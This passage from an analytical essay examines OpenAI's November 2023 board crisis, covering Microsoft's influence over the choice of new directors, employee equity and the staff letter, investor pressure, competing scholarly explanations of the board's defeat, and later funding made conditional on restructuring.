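Toner helped make the decision, so she has unusually direct knowledge of what influenced it. She also has a reason to favor this explanation, because it is easier to admit losing to one of the world's largest companies than misjudging one's own staff. But the order of events fits her account. The letter came within a day of Nadella's announcement and named Microsoft as the place where its signatories would go. Sutskever's testimony also fits. He said in his deposition that he withdrew his support for the dismissal because he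 "thought that OpenAI would be destroyed", and at the trial he called his reversal "a Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt.

Nadella denied at the trial that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement, Atkins reported. He said he had wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees". He may well have meant it, and the published messages contain no demand for Altman's return. But the offer weakened the board's control, because it made leaving safer for every employee. By Altman's account, Nadella had also joined in rejecting D'Angelo's proposal that weekend. Microsoft could therefore put heavy pressure on the directors without asking them to take Altman back.

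### The messages about new directors

By Tuesday, November 21, the negotiations had turned to who would replace the directors. Altman discussed names in a text thread with Nadella, Scott and, later, Smith. The court first released the thread with most names blacked out, and GeekWire published many of them in May 2026, after Nadella testified.

| Candidate | Background | Reaction from Microsoft's executives |
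|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene | Former chief executive of Google Cloud | Nadella objected; Scott wrote "Strong strong no" |
| Bing Gordon | Venture investor and former Amazon director | Scott suggested him; Nadella objected |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | Nadella suggested her |
| Ursula Burns | Former chief executive of Xerox | Nadella suggested her |
| Belinda Johnson | Former chief operating officer of Airbnb | Scott called her "great"; Nadella approved |
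| Anne Sweeney | Former president of Disney-ABC Television Group | Smith suggested her |
| Leslie Kilgore | Former marketing chief of Netflix | Smith suggested her; Scott agreed |
| Larry Summers | Former US Treasury secretary | Already in the plan; Smith thought him "too risky" |

Scott also went through a longer list of executives, including the president of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and a former chief executive of LinkedIn, and jokingly offered himself. Nadella gave that idea a thumbs down.

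Nadella testified that he objected to Greene and Gordon because they had ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI. The nonprofit might have had its own reasons to turn Greene down, since Google also competed with OpenAI, but Nadella said he was protecting Microsoft's interest.

Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested for the board had a background in safety. Nadella said he had not thought safety was the problem. He wanted a board with enough "maturity to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up", and said he had mostly proposed general business leaders.

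The old board had been divided over the same question. Before the crisis, it had considered adding an AI safety expert, and the candidates included the researchers Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra. According to Heath's account of her deposition, Toner testified that Altman stalled and contributed to a deadlock, and that his own candidates generally came from commercial startups. None of the three people who formed the new board specialized in AI safety.

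The thread supports a weaker claim than the one Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff made to reporters, that a for-profit corporation had been "essentially choosing the board members of the nonprofit". Altman proposed the final list himself. He had put Taylor forward as a director before the crisis, and McCauley testified that she doubted Taylor could be impartial about Altman. Summers joined despite Smith's objection, after Altman asked the Microsoft executives "can you guys live with it?" and Nadella asked to call Summers that night. Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board in March 2024, is the only person known to have done so after a Microsoft executive suggested her in the thread.

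Microsoft's objections to candidates may have mattered more than its suggestions. Neither Greene nor Gordon became a director, although the thread does not prove that either would have been chosen if Microsoft had not objected. GeekWire calls Microsoft's role "something closer to a shadow veto", which seems fair if the phrase means informal influence. Microsoft had no right to reject anyone, and its president's doubts about Summers did not keep him off the board.

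Nadella defended the discussions by saying that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started them to get his opinion, and that the board could have ignored it. Taylor testified that the outgoing board technically appointed the new one. Both points are legally correct. But the directors were not in the thread, so they may not have known which names Altman had dropped or kept to satisfy Microsoft. They needed Altman back to keep the staff, and while negotiating with them he was checking his proposals with Microsoft, which had offered to hire that staff. By then, ignoring Microsoft's opinion could have meant reopening an agreement the directors urgently needed.

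### The observer seat

Nadella had said publicly that Microsoft did not want a seat on OpenAI's board. Microsoft accepted a smaller role, and The Information later listed it as a "nonvoting board observer", which can normally attend board meetings and read the board's papers. On the night of Altman's return, Nadella welcomed the changes to the board as a first step toward "more stable, well-informed, and effective governance".

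The observer seat addressed part of Nadella's complaint about the dismissal. He testified that a director should have contacted him beforehand, since Microsoft was OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner". An observer would hear about disputes raised at a board meeting. But the directors could remove colleagues without holding a meeting, so an observer might have had no more warning than Nadella did in November 2023.

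Microsoft gave up its nonvoting observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024. It lost a source of information but kept its contractual right to approve changes to OpenAI's structure.

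## Employee shares and pressure from venture investors

Microsoft had offered jobs to OpenAI's employees, but most of them stood to gain more if Altman came back and they stayed. When the board dismissed him, employees were weeks away from being able to sell some of their profit participation units at nearly three times the valuation of the previous sale. The venture firms that wanted to buy those units had no vote on who ran OpenAI, but they also needed Altman to return and the staff to stay.

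### The tender offer led by Thrive Capital

No stock exchange listed OpenAI's units, so employees depended on occasional tender offers to turn theirs into cash. In April 2023, venture firms spent $300 million in a tender offer that valued the company at $29 billion (Mathews, 2023, *OpenAI’s venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table*). Thrive Capital, an investment firm led by Josh Kushner, then organized a larger purchase. Clark, in *Thrive Capital to Lead Purchase of OpenAI Employee Shares*, reported a valuation of at least $80 billion, and by November the figure was $86 billion.

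The Information reported that Thrive's group planned to buy up to $1 billion of units, and possibly more, from employees or other investors. Former employees could sell too. The money would go to the sellers, not to OpenAI. The expected buyers included Sound Ventures, the actor Ashton Kutcher's firm, which had committed about $100 million before the dismissal.

Lightcap estimated the staff's equity that November at $25 billion, excluding Sutskever's vested units. This was 25 times the size of the purchase, so most employees could have sold only a fraction of their units. The sale would also have confirmed a price for the units they kept and made later sales at that price or higher more likely.

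Altman's dismissal put the share sale in doubt, and employees who followed the news over the next few days could see that it depended on him. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell had told The Information that they expected either no deal or a lower valuation. That night the sale looked safe again, because OpenAI's staff were working to bring Altman back. By Monday he had accepted a job at Microsoft, and Mathews wrote that the sale would probably fail without him. After he was reinstated on Tuesday, the sale was going ahead again and was expected to close in December.

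The share sale took longer than that, and Trusted Insight (2024) was still describing the offer in February 2024, at the original $86 billion valuation. Sumability's *OpenAI Valued at $80 Billion After Microsoft-Backed Tender Offer*, which summarizes a New York Times report, gives the lower figure. At either valuation, the crisis had cost the sellers little or nothing.

### What one employee stood to gain or lose

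A hypothetical employee has units worth $2 million at the $86 billion valuation, and half of them are vested. In this example, a unit's value rises and falls in proportion to the company's value, which is a simplification because the units were capped.

| Outcome | What the employee has | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Altman returns and the sale goes ahead | About $2 million, a small part of it in cash | How OpenAI does later |
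| Altman stays away and OpenAI falls back to its April valuation | About $670,000, with no sale in prospect | Whether enough staff remain to rebuild |
| OpenAI collapses | Nothing from the units | How quickly a competitor hires the employee |
| The employee moves to Microsoft, which matches all equity | About $2 million | Whether Microsoft pays in full, in what form and how soon |

If every employee had sold the same proportion of units, $1 billion would have bought about 4% of them, including $80,000 worth from this employee. Some holders would have sold nothing, so others could have sold more.

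Altman's return was probably better for an employee than the move to Microsoft, although the two look equally good in the table. OpenAI's valuation had nearly tripled in seven months, and an employee who kept the units would profit if it rose again. A Microsoft package might have been easier to sell, but it was unlikely to grow as fast. Leaving for any other company would have been worse than either, since the employee would normally have forfeited the unvested $1 million.

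When employees began signing the letter to the board on Monday, Microsoft had not yet publicly promised to match their equity. Lightcap was working out the cost that day, and word may have spread, but the signatories cited only an assurance of jobs. Someone who signed on Monday morning could have lost the full $2 million by leaving. But signing cost nothing unless the board refused to give in, so an employee who cared only about money would have signed and hoped never to have to resign.

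### The letter to the board

According to messages in Field's account, Altman asked Murati on the night of Sunday, November 19, whether it was time to send the letter to the directors. Murati doubted that it would work and told him that the directors did not want his "hand on agi".

The letter went out on Monday. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reported more than 500 signatures. Vance, Ludlow and Savov counted about 600 that day, out of roughly 770 employees, in *OpenAI staff threaten to quit in favor of Microsoft*. The final total is usually given as 745, although Field gives more than 750. Either figure is about 97% of the workforce.

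The signatories accused the directors of jeopardizing OpenAI's work through their handling of Altman's and Brockman's removal. They wrote that they could not work for people who "lack competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees." Askhoma's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* quotes them accusing the board of "negotiating in bad faith" with OpenAI's executives. They also objected to Toner's remark about the destruction of the company, which was a terrible argument to make to people whose jobs and savings depended on the company.

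Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* quotes the employees' demands that all the current directors resign, that the board appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and that it reinstate Altman and Brockman. The threat was slightly ambiguous, because the signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign", then that they would do so "imminently" if the board did not comply.

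The staff did not get everything they asked for. Hurd did not return to the board, and D'Angelo kept his seat. They stayed anyway, so at least some of them probably cared more about Altman's return than about removing every director.

### Why nearly everyone signed

The financial motive is the easiest to document. The sale was close, its prospects depended on Altman's, and some would-be sellers said so at the time. Greg Brockman had once asked himself in his diary what would take him to $1 billion. According to Heath, he testified that the mission was his primary motivation and that the money "definitely mattered". But Brockman and three senior researchers resigned on Friday, two days before Microsoft announced any plan to hire them, which people trying to protect their unvested units would not have done.

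According to Lightcap's messages, Sutskever's vested units were worth $4 billion, so he had more to lose than almost anyone when he voted to dismiss Altman. He testified that on the Saturday after the dismissal he "was not concerned" about losing his equity, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. His lawyer would not let him say what it was worth. At the trial he valued his stake at about $5 billion as of November 2025, Reuters reported. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because $4 billion is almost 5% of an $86 billion company, while $5 billion is 1% of the $500 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in 2025. He may have sold units, and later investment would have diluted the rest, but he also testified that his interest had grown since he left. The $4 billion is best treated as a rough estimate.

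His stake, whatever its exact value, did not stop him from voting for the dismissal. Changing his mind protected that stake, but he explained the change as an attempt to save OpenAI from destruction. According to CTech, he testified that he had deliberately stayed off the internet that weekend and at first knew nothing of the staff's revolt or Microsoft's plans. He may therefore have underestimated the danger to the company until late in the weekend, which would explain his reversal without a financial motive.

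Many employees were truly loyal to Altman and showed it publicly. Hundreds posted hearts in an online campaign to support his reinstatement, and many posted the phrase "OpenAI is nothing without its people". That slogan is about the staff, though, and those who signed the employee letter did not necessarily have confidence in Altman. Murati signed first and Sutskever signed too, after the two of them had supplied most of the written case against him.

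Murati's testimony gives the fullest account of why someone who distrusted Altman would want him back. She said she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors to explain more fully why they had dismissed him, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. She feared "the company completely blowing up". Her messages from the time support this. On Monday morning she asked Nadella for a public statement that would bring the team together, because it was "very important that we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. Robertson and colleagues noted her testimony that the problems she had complained about continued after Altman's return, and that he still delayed decisions and told people what they wanted to hear.

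Murati also objected that the board had not been transparent. Most employees had good reason to agree, since all they had was a public statement with no examples. But Murati had heard the directors' reasons by Sunday night. If Toner was right that Murati could have told her team about her own complaints, then Murati, the first person to sign the staff's letter, was partly responsible for the silence that angered them.

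Pressure from colleagues is the motive with the least direct evidence, partly because people rarely admit to it. But the conditions for it existed, since executives had signed, the campaign was public, and each new signature would have made a missing name more conspicuous. Altman also had help with publicity. The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the communications consultant Chris Lehane encouraged him to use social media, and that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, sent a journalist negative information about the board. Toner said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. She had lost her seat partly because of the letter, so this explanation was convenient for her, but it is not implausible.

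These motives are very hard to separate, because all of them gave an employee a reason to sign. The growth from 500 signatures to more than 700 could mean that people were following their colleagues, or that employees who already agreed were simply finding out about the letter. Comparing signatures with holdings would not help much, because when 97% of a workforce signs, those with few units and those with many must have signed at nearly the same rate. The best test would have been how many people left for Microsoft, but the agreement of November 21 meant that nobody had to decide whether to go.

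### What the venture investors did

Thrive had the most immediate stake in the outcome because it was leading a purchase it had not yet completed. That weekend it joined Microsoft, Tiger Global and other investors in trying to get Altman reinstated, according to *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman's return* (Mollman, 2023). The group also wanted to replace the board and was reviewing possible directors, including Taylor. The investors were working toward Altman's own terms, since he had told them he would want a new board and a new governance structure if he returned.

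Sequoia also lobbied for Altman's return, according to press reports at the time. Mathews named Khosla Ventures, Thrive, Tiger Global, Sequoia and a16z among the firms whose investments were in question, but did not attribute any particular action to Khosla.

Some of the venture firms also considered suing the directors. Forbes reported this over the weekend, and Mathews' sources said on Monday that the firms were still discussing it and that several would probably help pay for a lawsuit. Neither Mathews nor Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO's abrupt firing* (2023) identified the firms. It was not clear what they would accuse the directors of.

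Microsoft's offer made the venture firms' position worse. Until Sunday night, they and Microsoft had wanted much the same thing. But if Altman and the staff moved to Microsoft, it could continue the work, while the venture firms would keep claims on a company that had lost its employees. Reuters reported that the firms feared losing hundreds of millions of dollars. Altman's move to Microsoft would be tolerable for Nadella but close to the worst result for them, so they needed him to return to OpenAI.

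### Why a lawsuit would have been weak

Investors and staff were entitled to nearly all of OpenAI's early profit, but their stakes gave them no vote. Reuters reported that Microsoft owned 49% of the business, other investors and employees owned 49%, and the nonprofit owned 2%. A filing by Musk's lawyers, quoted by Heath, describes Microsoft's 49% and the nonprofit's 2% as shares of profit that would apply until outside investors had received returns totaling $261 billion.

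Shareholders in an ordinary company can argue that directors breached a duty to the corporation and damaged the value of the shares. OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders to make that claim. "There is nobody exactly who is in the seat of an injured investor," the law professor Minor Myers told Reuters. The operating agreement also put the mission ahead of profit.

Paul Weitzel, another law professor, pointed out that the business was a limited liability company, which allows the parties to narrow directors' duties even further. He expected investors to have a "weak case" even if they found a way to sue, because the law gives companies wide latitude over business decisions, including those that turn out badly. He noted that Apple had fired Steve Jobs. Investors would have had a better chance with evidence of self-dealing, but nobody had accused the four directors of dismissing Altman to enrich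 themselves.

One of the grievances behind Altman's dismissal began partly as a concern about fairness to the investors who now wanted him back. Toner testified that the directors became concerned about the OpenAI Startup Fund after people at a dinner asked D'Angelo about conflicts between the fund and OpenAI's investors. The board initially wanted to know whether it was fair to those investors for OpenAI to contribute engineering time to the fund's companies.

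A suit would also have been too slow, because the investors needed Altman back within days, before the staff left, and a court was unlikely to rule that quickly. The threat of a suit could still have worried individual directors, who faced the prospect of years of litigation against wealthy opponents. No one has cited that threat in published testimony as a reason for the directors' decision, whereas Toner did cite Microsoft's offer.

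The investors' remaining influence came from their money. One commentator told Fortune that they had little formal say but "a lot to say because they provide the capital." OpenAI would need more capital, and a board that had just wiped out its investors would have struggled to raise any. The pending sale also affected employees directly, because Thrive had agreed to a price under Altman and might not pay it without him. Employees could see that risk without Thrive threatening to withdraw, and no published account says that it did. Myers thought the employees had more leverage over the board than the venture firms did, and the firms probably had their strongest influence through those employees.

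The investors' effect on the choice of directors is less certain. Taylor was on the investors' list by Sunday morning, was named in the staff's letter on Monday and became chair on Tuesday. But Altman had proposed him before the crisis, so the investors may only have been supporting a candidate Altman already favored.

### Vested units as a reason to keep quiet

Equity could also discourage employees from criticizing the company. In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, and that its terms let it cancel the vested equity of anyone who refused. Altman said that he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Critics accused him of lying about what he knew.

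The hypothetical employee with $1 million in vested units would have had to promise silence on leaving or risk losing the $1 million. This pressure would have worked even if OpenAI never cancelled any units. Because the units were so difficult to sell, a former employee might have faced that risk for years before the next tender offer.

Current and former employees soon complained about other restrictions. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* discussed an open letter in which a group that included two people from Google DeepMind wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns about risks.

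The exit terms probably had little to do with the letter of November 2023, whose signatories were still employees and mostly hoped to remain so. If the terms were already in force, the directors could in principle have used them to discourage a mass departure, although Microsoft's promise to match equity would have made them less effective. The terms mattered more because they gave former employees who doubted Altman, or who had signed the letter reluctantly, a financial reason not to say so in public. The scarcity of such accounts from the months after the crisis is therefore weak evidence that the staff were as united as their signatures suggested.

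## Whether the board lost to capital or to its own mistakes

The four directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court or regulator overruled them, but they still lost. One explanation is that capital won, because the people who could withhold money, computing and labor decided the outcome. Another is that the directors defeated themselves, because they gave no specific reasons, consulted no major partner, had no lasting successor and lost the support of senior staff. A third is that Altman won as an executive, with investors as his allies. These explanations overlap, but they imply different things about what a better-prepared board could have achieved.

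### The case that capital won

The most direct evidence for this view is Toner's testimony that Microsoft's offer to hire the staff changed the directors' thinking about how to pursue the mission.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, an unsigned 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, has the most developed theory of why such an offer would work. "Amoral drift" is a term from the professors Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it for the way public companies lose their social aims. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by doing something harmful. Each small shareholder knows that one vote hardly matters, feels little responsibility for the result and sells. Directors who want to keep control expect this and choose the harmful strategy themselves.

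OpenAI had protected itself against this, since no investor could vote out a director. But it paid its staff and Microsoft partly in claims on future profit, because a startup has little else to offer people who can demand a high price. The chapter calls such groups "superstakeholders". Their claims make them want profit as much as any shareholder does, and they can also stop the work. Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI would be effectively paralyzed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

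The law professor Roberto Tallarita had reached a similar conclusion within weeks of the crisis. In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), he argued that AI companies need so much cash that even creative governance structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive".

Timing is the main difficulty with this explanation. Microsoft had the same money, computers and license on Friday as on Monday, yet on Friday it publicly reaffirmed its commitment to OpenAI and to Murati as interim chief executive. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, note this statement but add that Microsoft privately pressed hard for Altman's return. Even so, Microsoft announced its own lab only after the weekend's talks had failed.

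Microsoft's offer also needed employees who wanted to leave. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, promised to match the pay of anyone who left OpenAI (Hetzner, 2023, *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*), but nobody credits Salesforce with bringing Altman back. Microsoft's offer was stronger because Altman would be there and the staff could continue the same work, but it still depended on their anger at the directors.

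If capital decided the outcome, better preparation would only have delayed the directors' defeat, with one exception. They could probably have replaced Altman with someone who kept the business growing, since neither Microsoft nor the staff would have lost much. They would still have failed if they had tried to slow the business down, which is the kind of decision the nonprofit's control existed to protect.

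### The case that the directors failed

Nadella gave the harshest description of the directors' conduct at the trial in May 2026, when he called the dismissal "amateur city". Courthouse News reported that he had talked to board members but could not get clear answers about their reasons, and that he thought there might have been some "jealousies". Luciano-Adams reports that Nadella also suspected miscommunication.

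Nadella had reason to blame the board, since he was defending Microsoft against the claim that it had helped to take over a charity. But the criticism predates the trial. IMD's *OpenAI the future is looking great for AI less so for humanity*, a business school's commentary from November 2023, described "an air of desperate amateurishness" in the affair. The board's appointment of two interim chief executives in five days is also hard to defend.

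Hwang and Lund (2025), in the Columbia Law Review, blame the directors' motives as well as their methods. Legal scholars often worry that nobody polices a nonprofit's managers, because it has no shareholders. Hwang and Lund argue that employees who joined for the mission can do this, and use OpenAI as an example. In their account, the crisis came from personal friction. Sutskever resented a colleague's promotion to his own level, and the directors felt excluded after Altman met investors in the Middle East. They say the directors dismissed a successful chief executive over "little more than their bruised egos", and the staff saved the mission from the directors.

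This argument has several weaknesses:

- Sutskever's and Murati's sworn evidence against Altman is difficult to reduce to bruised egos.
- Hwang and Lund place Microsoft's announcement after the staff letter. It came first, and the letter cited it, so the signatories were taking less of a risk than this account implies.
- They argue elsewhere in the same essay that pay linked to a company's stock performance can weaken employees' commitment to a purpose. OpenAI's staff had a similar stake in the company's value, which makes them a poor example of people acting for the mission alone.

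Hwang and Lund do acknowledge that enforcement by employees can harm an organization as well as help it.

Fried and Reiter focus more on the position of OpenAI's directors than on their motives. They call the directors "self-appointed mission guardians", people who can override investors but answer to nobody. The usual criticism is that such guardians give in to investors and do too little. Fried and Reiter argue that they can also do too much, because nobody can replace them and no incentive ties them to the mission. They may then cause "double trouble" by hurting both investors and the mission.

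Fried and Reiter compare OpenAI to the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors protect the company's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the license of the firm that sold the ice cream in Israel. Unilever objected, and the following year it arranged for the licensee to keep selling it there permanently. Fried and Reiter argue that OpenAI's directors acted at least partly out of concern for safety. Altman stayed, most of the directors left, and Sutskever and Murati later left to start competing companies.

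Fried and Reiter doubt that "normal directors", whom investors could remove, would have caused either crisis. They are probably right, but such directors would have avoided the one at OpenAI mainly by keeping a chief executive whom investors liked, and then there would have been little point in having a nonprofit in control. Two companies are also a small sample, and WilmerHale's finding that safety concerns did not cause the dismissal weakens the parallel. Fried and Reiter concede that the directors may have had other motives but argue that the damage was the same. They thank Summers, who joined the board as part of the settlement, for his comments on the paper.

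The best defense of the directors is that intervening was part of their job. Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024) point out in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* that OpenAI's carefully written commitments to its charitable purposes were worthless unless directors enforced them. They conclude that the directors acted responsibly if Altman's lack of transparency kept them from judging whether he was advancing those purposes. This conclusion relies on press reports and is conditional on their accuracy, which the later testimony mostly supports.

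That defends the decision to dismiss Altman but not how the directors carried it out. Their excuse for how they did it is that preparation conflicted with secrecy. Every call to an investor, an executive or a possible successor would have increased the risk that Altman found out.

If the directors' mistakes decided the outcome, a board with specific examples, Murati's public support and a credible successor could have kept enough of the staff. Microsoft might have continued to work with the new leadership, as it said on Friday that it would.

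### The directors' silence

The board's most damaging mistake was probably its failure to explain itself. IAI's *We need to democratize AI* criticized the power of four unelected people who had justified themselves only "in the vaguest of terms". Even Aprill and colleagues, who were sympathetic to the departed directors, called them "rather tight-lipped".

It is unclear whether lawyers told the directors to say so little, but they had plausible legal reasons to. A public accusation of lying invites a defamation suit, especially when much of the evidence is secondhand. However, the directors had already publicly accused Altman of a lack of candor. Legal caution could explain why they withheld details from the public, but not why they withheld them from Nadella, whom they could have asked to keep the conversation confidential.

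The source of their evidence gave the directors another reason to be careful. Publishing the charges in Sutskever's memo on Friday would have exposed Murati as its main source on her first day as interim chief executive. By Monday she had sided with Altman, and a public dispute with their main source could have destroyed what credibility the directors had left.

But some of the board's complaints did not depend on Murati, such as those about the launch of ChatGPT and the OpenAI Startup Fund. Sharing either example would have given the staff more information than the announcement did. Toner described the ChatGPT incident publicly six months later, too late to affect the outcome. Concern about the evidence explains part of the board's silence, and the rest looks like a misjudgment.

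### The case that Altman won

Aprill and colleagues also suggested that OpenAI's formal structure no longer reflected who ran it. They wrote that, whether or not the directors were right about Altman, he seemed to have gathered so much power in the company and in Silicon Valley that "he was in charge and not the board".

Messages that became public later give this view more support than it had in January 2024. OpenAI's executives kept Altman informed even after his dismissal, and he proposed the new board. Some investors also backed him in public. In a post that Hetzner quotes, Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested early, praised Sutskever's change of heart, urged the other directors to follow Sutskever, and questioned whether the board had given proper notice of its meeting.

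Altman and the investors mostly wanted the same thing, so his influence is hard to separate from theirs. The few points where they differed reveal more. Microsoft was ready to have him run a lab there, but he returned to OpenAI, as the venture firms preferred. He accepted Summers on the board despite Smith's doubts, though neither candidate Nadella opposed joined it. Altman therefore took the investors' wishes into account but did not simply carry them out.

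Altman's victory was also incomplete, because he made concessions to return. Much of his power came from Microsoft's resources, and some of the people who demanded his return did not trust him and mainly wanted to save the company.

If Altman's personal following decided the outcome, money mattered less than it seemed, because an equally popular chief executive could have defeated the board of a charity with no investors. In that case, better explanations would have helped the directors only a little. Their best chance would have been a successor whom the staff were just as willing to follow.

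### What better preparation could have changed

The directors had several ways to prepare, and each carried its own risk.

| Step | Possible benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Give the staff specific examples on Friday | Fewer employees suspect a power struggle | A public fight over claims the directors had not checked |
| Secure Murati's public support first | The staff hear the reasons from a leader they know | She refuses, or Altman finds out |
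| Explain the reasons to Nadella in advance | Microsoft backs the successor | Microsoft warns Altman or tries to stop the dismissal |
| Find a permanent successor | No second change of leader that weekend | A search is hard to keep secret |
| Wait until the tender offer closes | Staff have sold some units and have less to fear | Buyers accuse the board of hiding its plans from them |

Murati's support was probably the most valuable. When the directors told her of their decision on Thursday evening, they could have asked her to explain it to the staff. If she had refused, they would have learned before the dismissal that their plan depended on someone who would not defend it.

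Preparation would have helped the board most between Friday and Sunday, while Microsoft still publicly supported Murati and the staff had not organized. By Monday, a good explanation might have persuaded some employees, but the rest could still have accepted Microsoft's offer of jobs. Most likely, the directors' mistakes turned a dispute over one executive into a threat to the whole company, and capital then made that threat impossible to resist. Neither would have been enough alone, because Microsoft could not have hired away a contented workforce, and the board might have survived a revolt, even after its mistakes, if the employees had had nowhere else to go.

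The two causes may have a common origin. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that the directors misread the staff and Microsoft because they were so far removed from both. The chapter is openly speculative here, but its suggestion is consistent with WilmerHale's finding that the directors did not expect the dismissal to destabilize the company. A board that included investors or their representatives would have heard objections early. OpenAI had denied investors board votes to protect the directors' judgment, but this also left the directors with fewer people to warn them.

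It also left them with few allies. Directors of an ordinary company who face a revolt can appeal to the shareholders who elected them, but OpenAI's directors served humanity as a whole and had no such voters to turn to. Aprill and colleagues identify the Delaware attorney general as the authority best placed to protect the charity's purposes, but they describe the state as "remarkably hands-off" and doubt that regulators had the budgets to act effectively.

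### The exchange in The Economist

Toner and McCauley gave their explanation in a May 2024 essay for The Economist, *AI firms mustn't govern themselves*. They argued that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives, so AI companies needed outside regulation. They cited the departure of senior safety-focused staff after Altman's return as evidence that OpenAI's experiment in self-governance was failing.

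Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine within days. They described Altman as "highly forthcoming" and defended the steps the board was taking on safety, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors* (2024). They also wrote that OpenAI had held discussions with government officials around the world.

Taylor and Summers's reply did not fully answer Toner and McCauley's argument. Taylor and Summers could describe how Altman treated them after November 2023, but they were not on the board when he allegedly misled it. Having just survived a dismissal over candor, Altman also had strong reason to be candid with the new directors. More importantly, Toner and McCauley's claim was about incentives and would hold even if Altman were perfectly honest. The most relevant part of the reply concerned the board's safety measures, but these had not yet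 been tested in a serious conflict with investors.

In their essay, Toner and McCauley attribute their defeat to profit incentives without considering that better-prepared directors might have resisted those incentives for longer. The failure of one board under pressure does not show that every such board must fail.

In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, defended the former directors against a different charge, that they had been willing to destroy the company. He argued that their agreement to resign and reinstate Altman showed they sincerely preferred to keep OpenAI alive. His argument is persuasive about their intentions that Tuesday, although Toner's earlier remark to the executives had given the staff reason to doubt those intentions.

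Tallarita supports the call for regulation without relying on the former directors' account. He argues that if an AI system became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a safety-minded board to "pull the plug". Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) quotes his conclusion that innovations in corporate governance "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks". He accepts that good corporate governance can help until governments act.

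After the Musk trial, an opinion article in Fortune (2026) proposed a middle course in which courts would scrutinize decisions about AI's effects on society. The scrutiny would be similar to what courts already apply when they examine whether a board took its job seriously in selling a company or dismissing a chief executive. The directors of November 2023 might have struggled under such a test because they acted so hastily. A more careful process would have given them a better record to show a judge, but they would still have needed to persuade the staff to stay.

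## How later funding was made conditional on restructuring

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, less than a year after Altman's return. The following March, the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion. Investors still had no vote on the nonprofit's board, but both deals set deadlines for OpenAI to change its corporate structure, and missing them could cost the company billions of dollars.

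### OpenAI's case for ordinary shares

OpenAI explained its plan publicly on December 27, 2024. OpenAI (2024) wrote that large companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI and that it once again needed more capital than it had imagined. It said investors wanted to back the company but that, for sums this large, they "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness."

OpenAI therefore proposed to turn the capped-profit company into a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares. The PBC would run and control the business. The nonprofit would receive shares in it, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and hire its own staff for charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

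OpenAI also complained that its existing structure did not let directors take investors' interests directly into account. The company had intended this in 2019, because the mission was supposed to come before profit. Becoming a PBC would change what directors had to consider as well as what investors could earn.

OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025) told California's attorney general more specifically that many potential investors had declined to join recent rounds because the company could not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests". Meanwhile, Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI that year and Google $75 billion, and Musk's xAI had raised more than $12 billion. The response did not name any investor who had declined or estimate how much money OpenAI had lost. OpenAI's lawyers were trying to persuade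 an official who could block the restructuring, so they had a reason to emphasize the old structure's drawbacks.

Demand for OpenAI's products was another argument for raising more money. In a letter that OpenAI published in May 2025, Altman wrote that the company could not supply nearly as much AI as people wanted and had to limit usage.

Investors objected to the old structure's cap on their returns and to the nonprofit's control, which let directors they had not chosen make decisions that could hurt them. Michael Labriola, a lawyer who had advised Stability AI on its fundraising, said that removing the nonprofit's control would significantly increase OpenAI's value to investors, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*. The AI newsletter Obsolete wrote that investors had reportedly balked at that control after Altman's dismissal. This is plausible, because four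 directors had put an $86 billion company at risk over a weekend without consulting any of its investors.

OpenAI eventually removed the cap on investors' returns but, after a change of plan in May 2025, left the nonprofit formally in control.

### The October 2024 round

The $6.6 billion round valued OpenAI at $157 billion, more than 80% above the valuation in the earlier tender offer. Heise's *OpenAI receives fresh money from Microsoft, Nvidia & Co* reports that Thrive was the largest investor and that Microsoft and Nvidia also took part. The investors bought convertible notes, which are loans that later convert into shares at an agreed valuation.

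Weeks before the round closed, Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI's stunning $150 billion valuation hinges on upending corporate structure, sources say* (2024) had reported that the price depended on OpenAI changing its structure and removing the profit cap. If it failed, it would have to renegotiate the valuation at which the notes converted, probably to a lower figure. The final agreement gave OpenAI two years, until about October 2026. Accounts of what investors could do after that vary:

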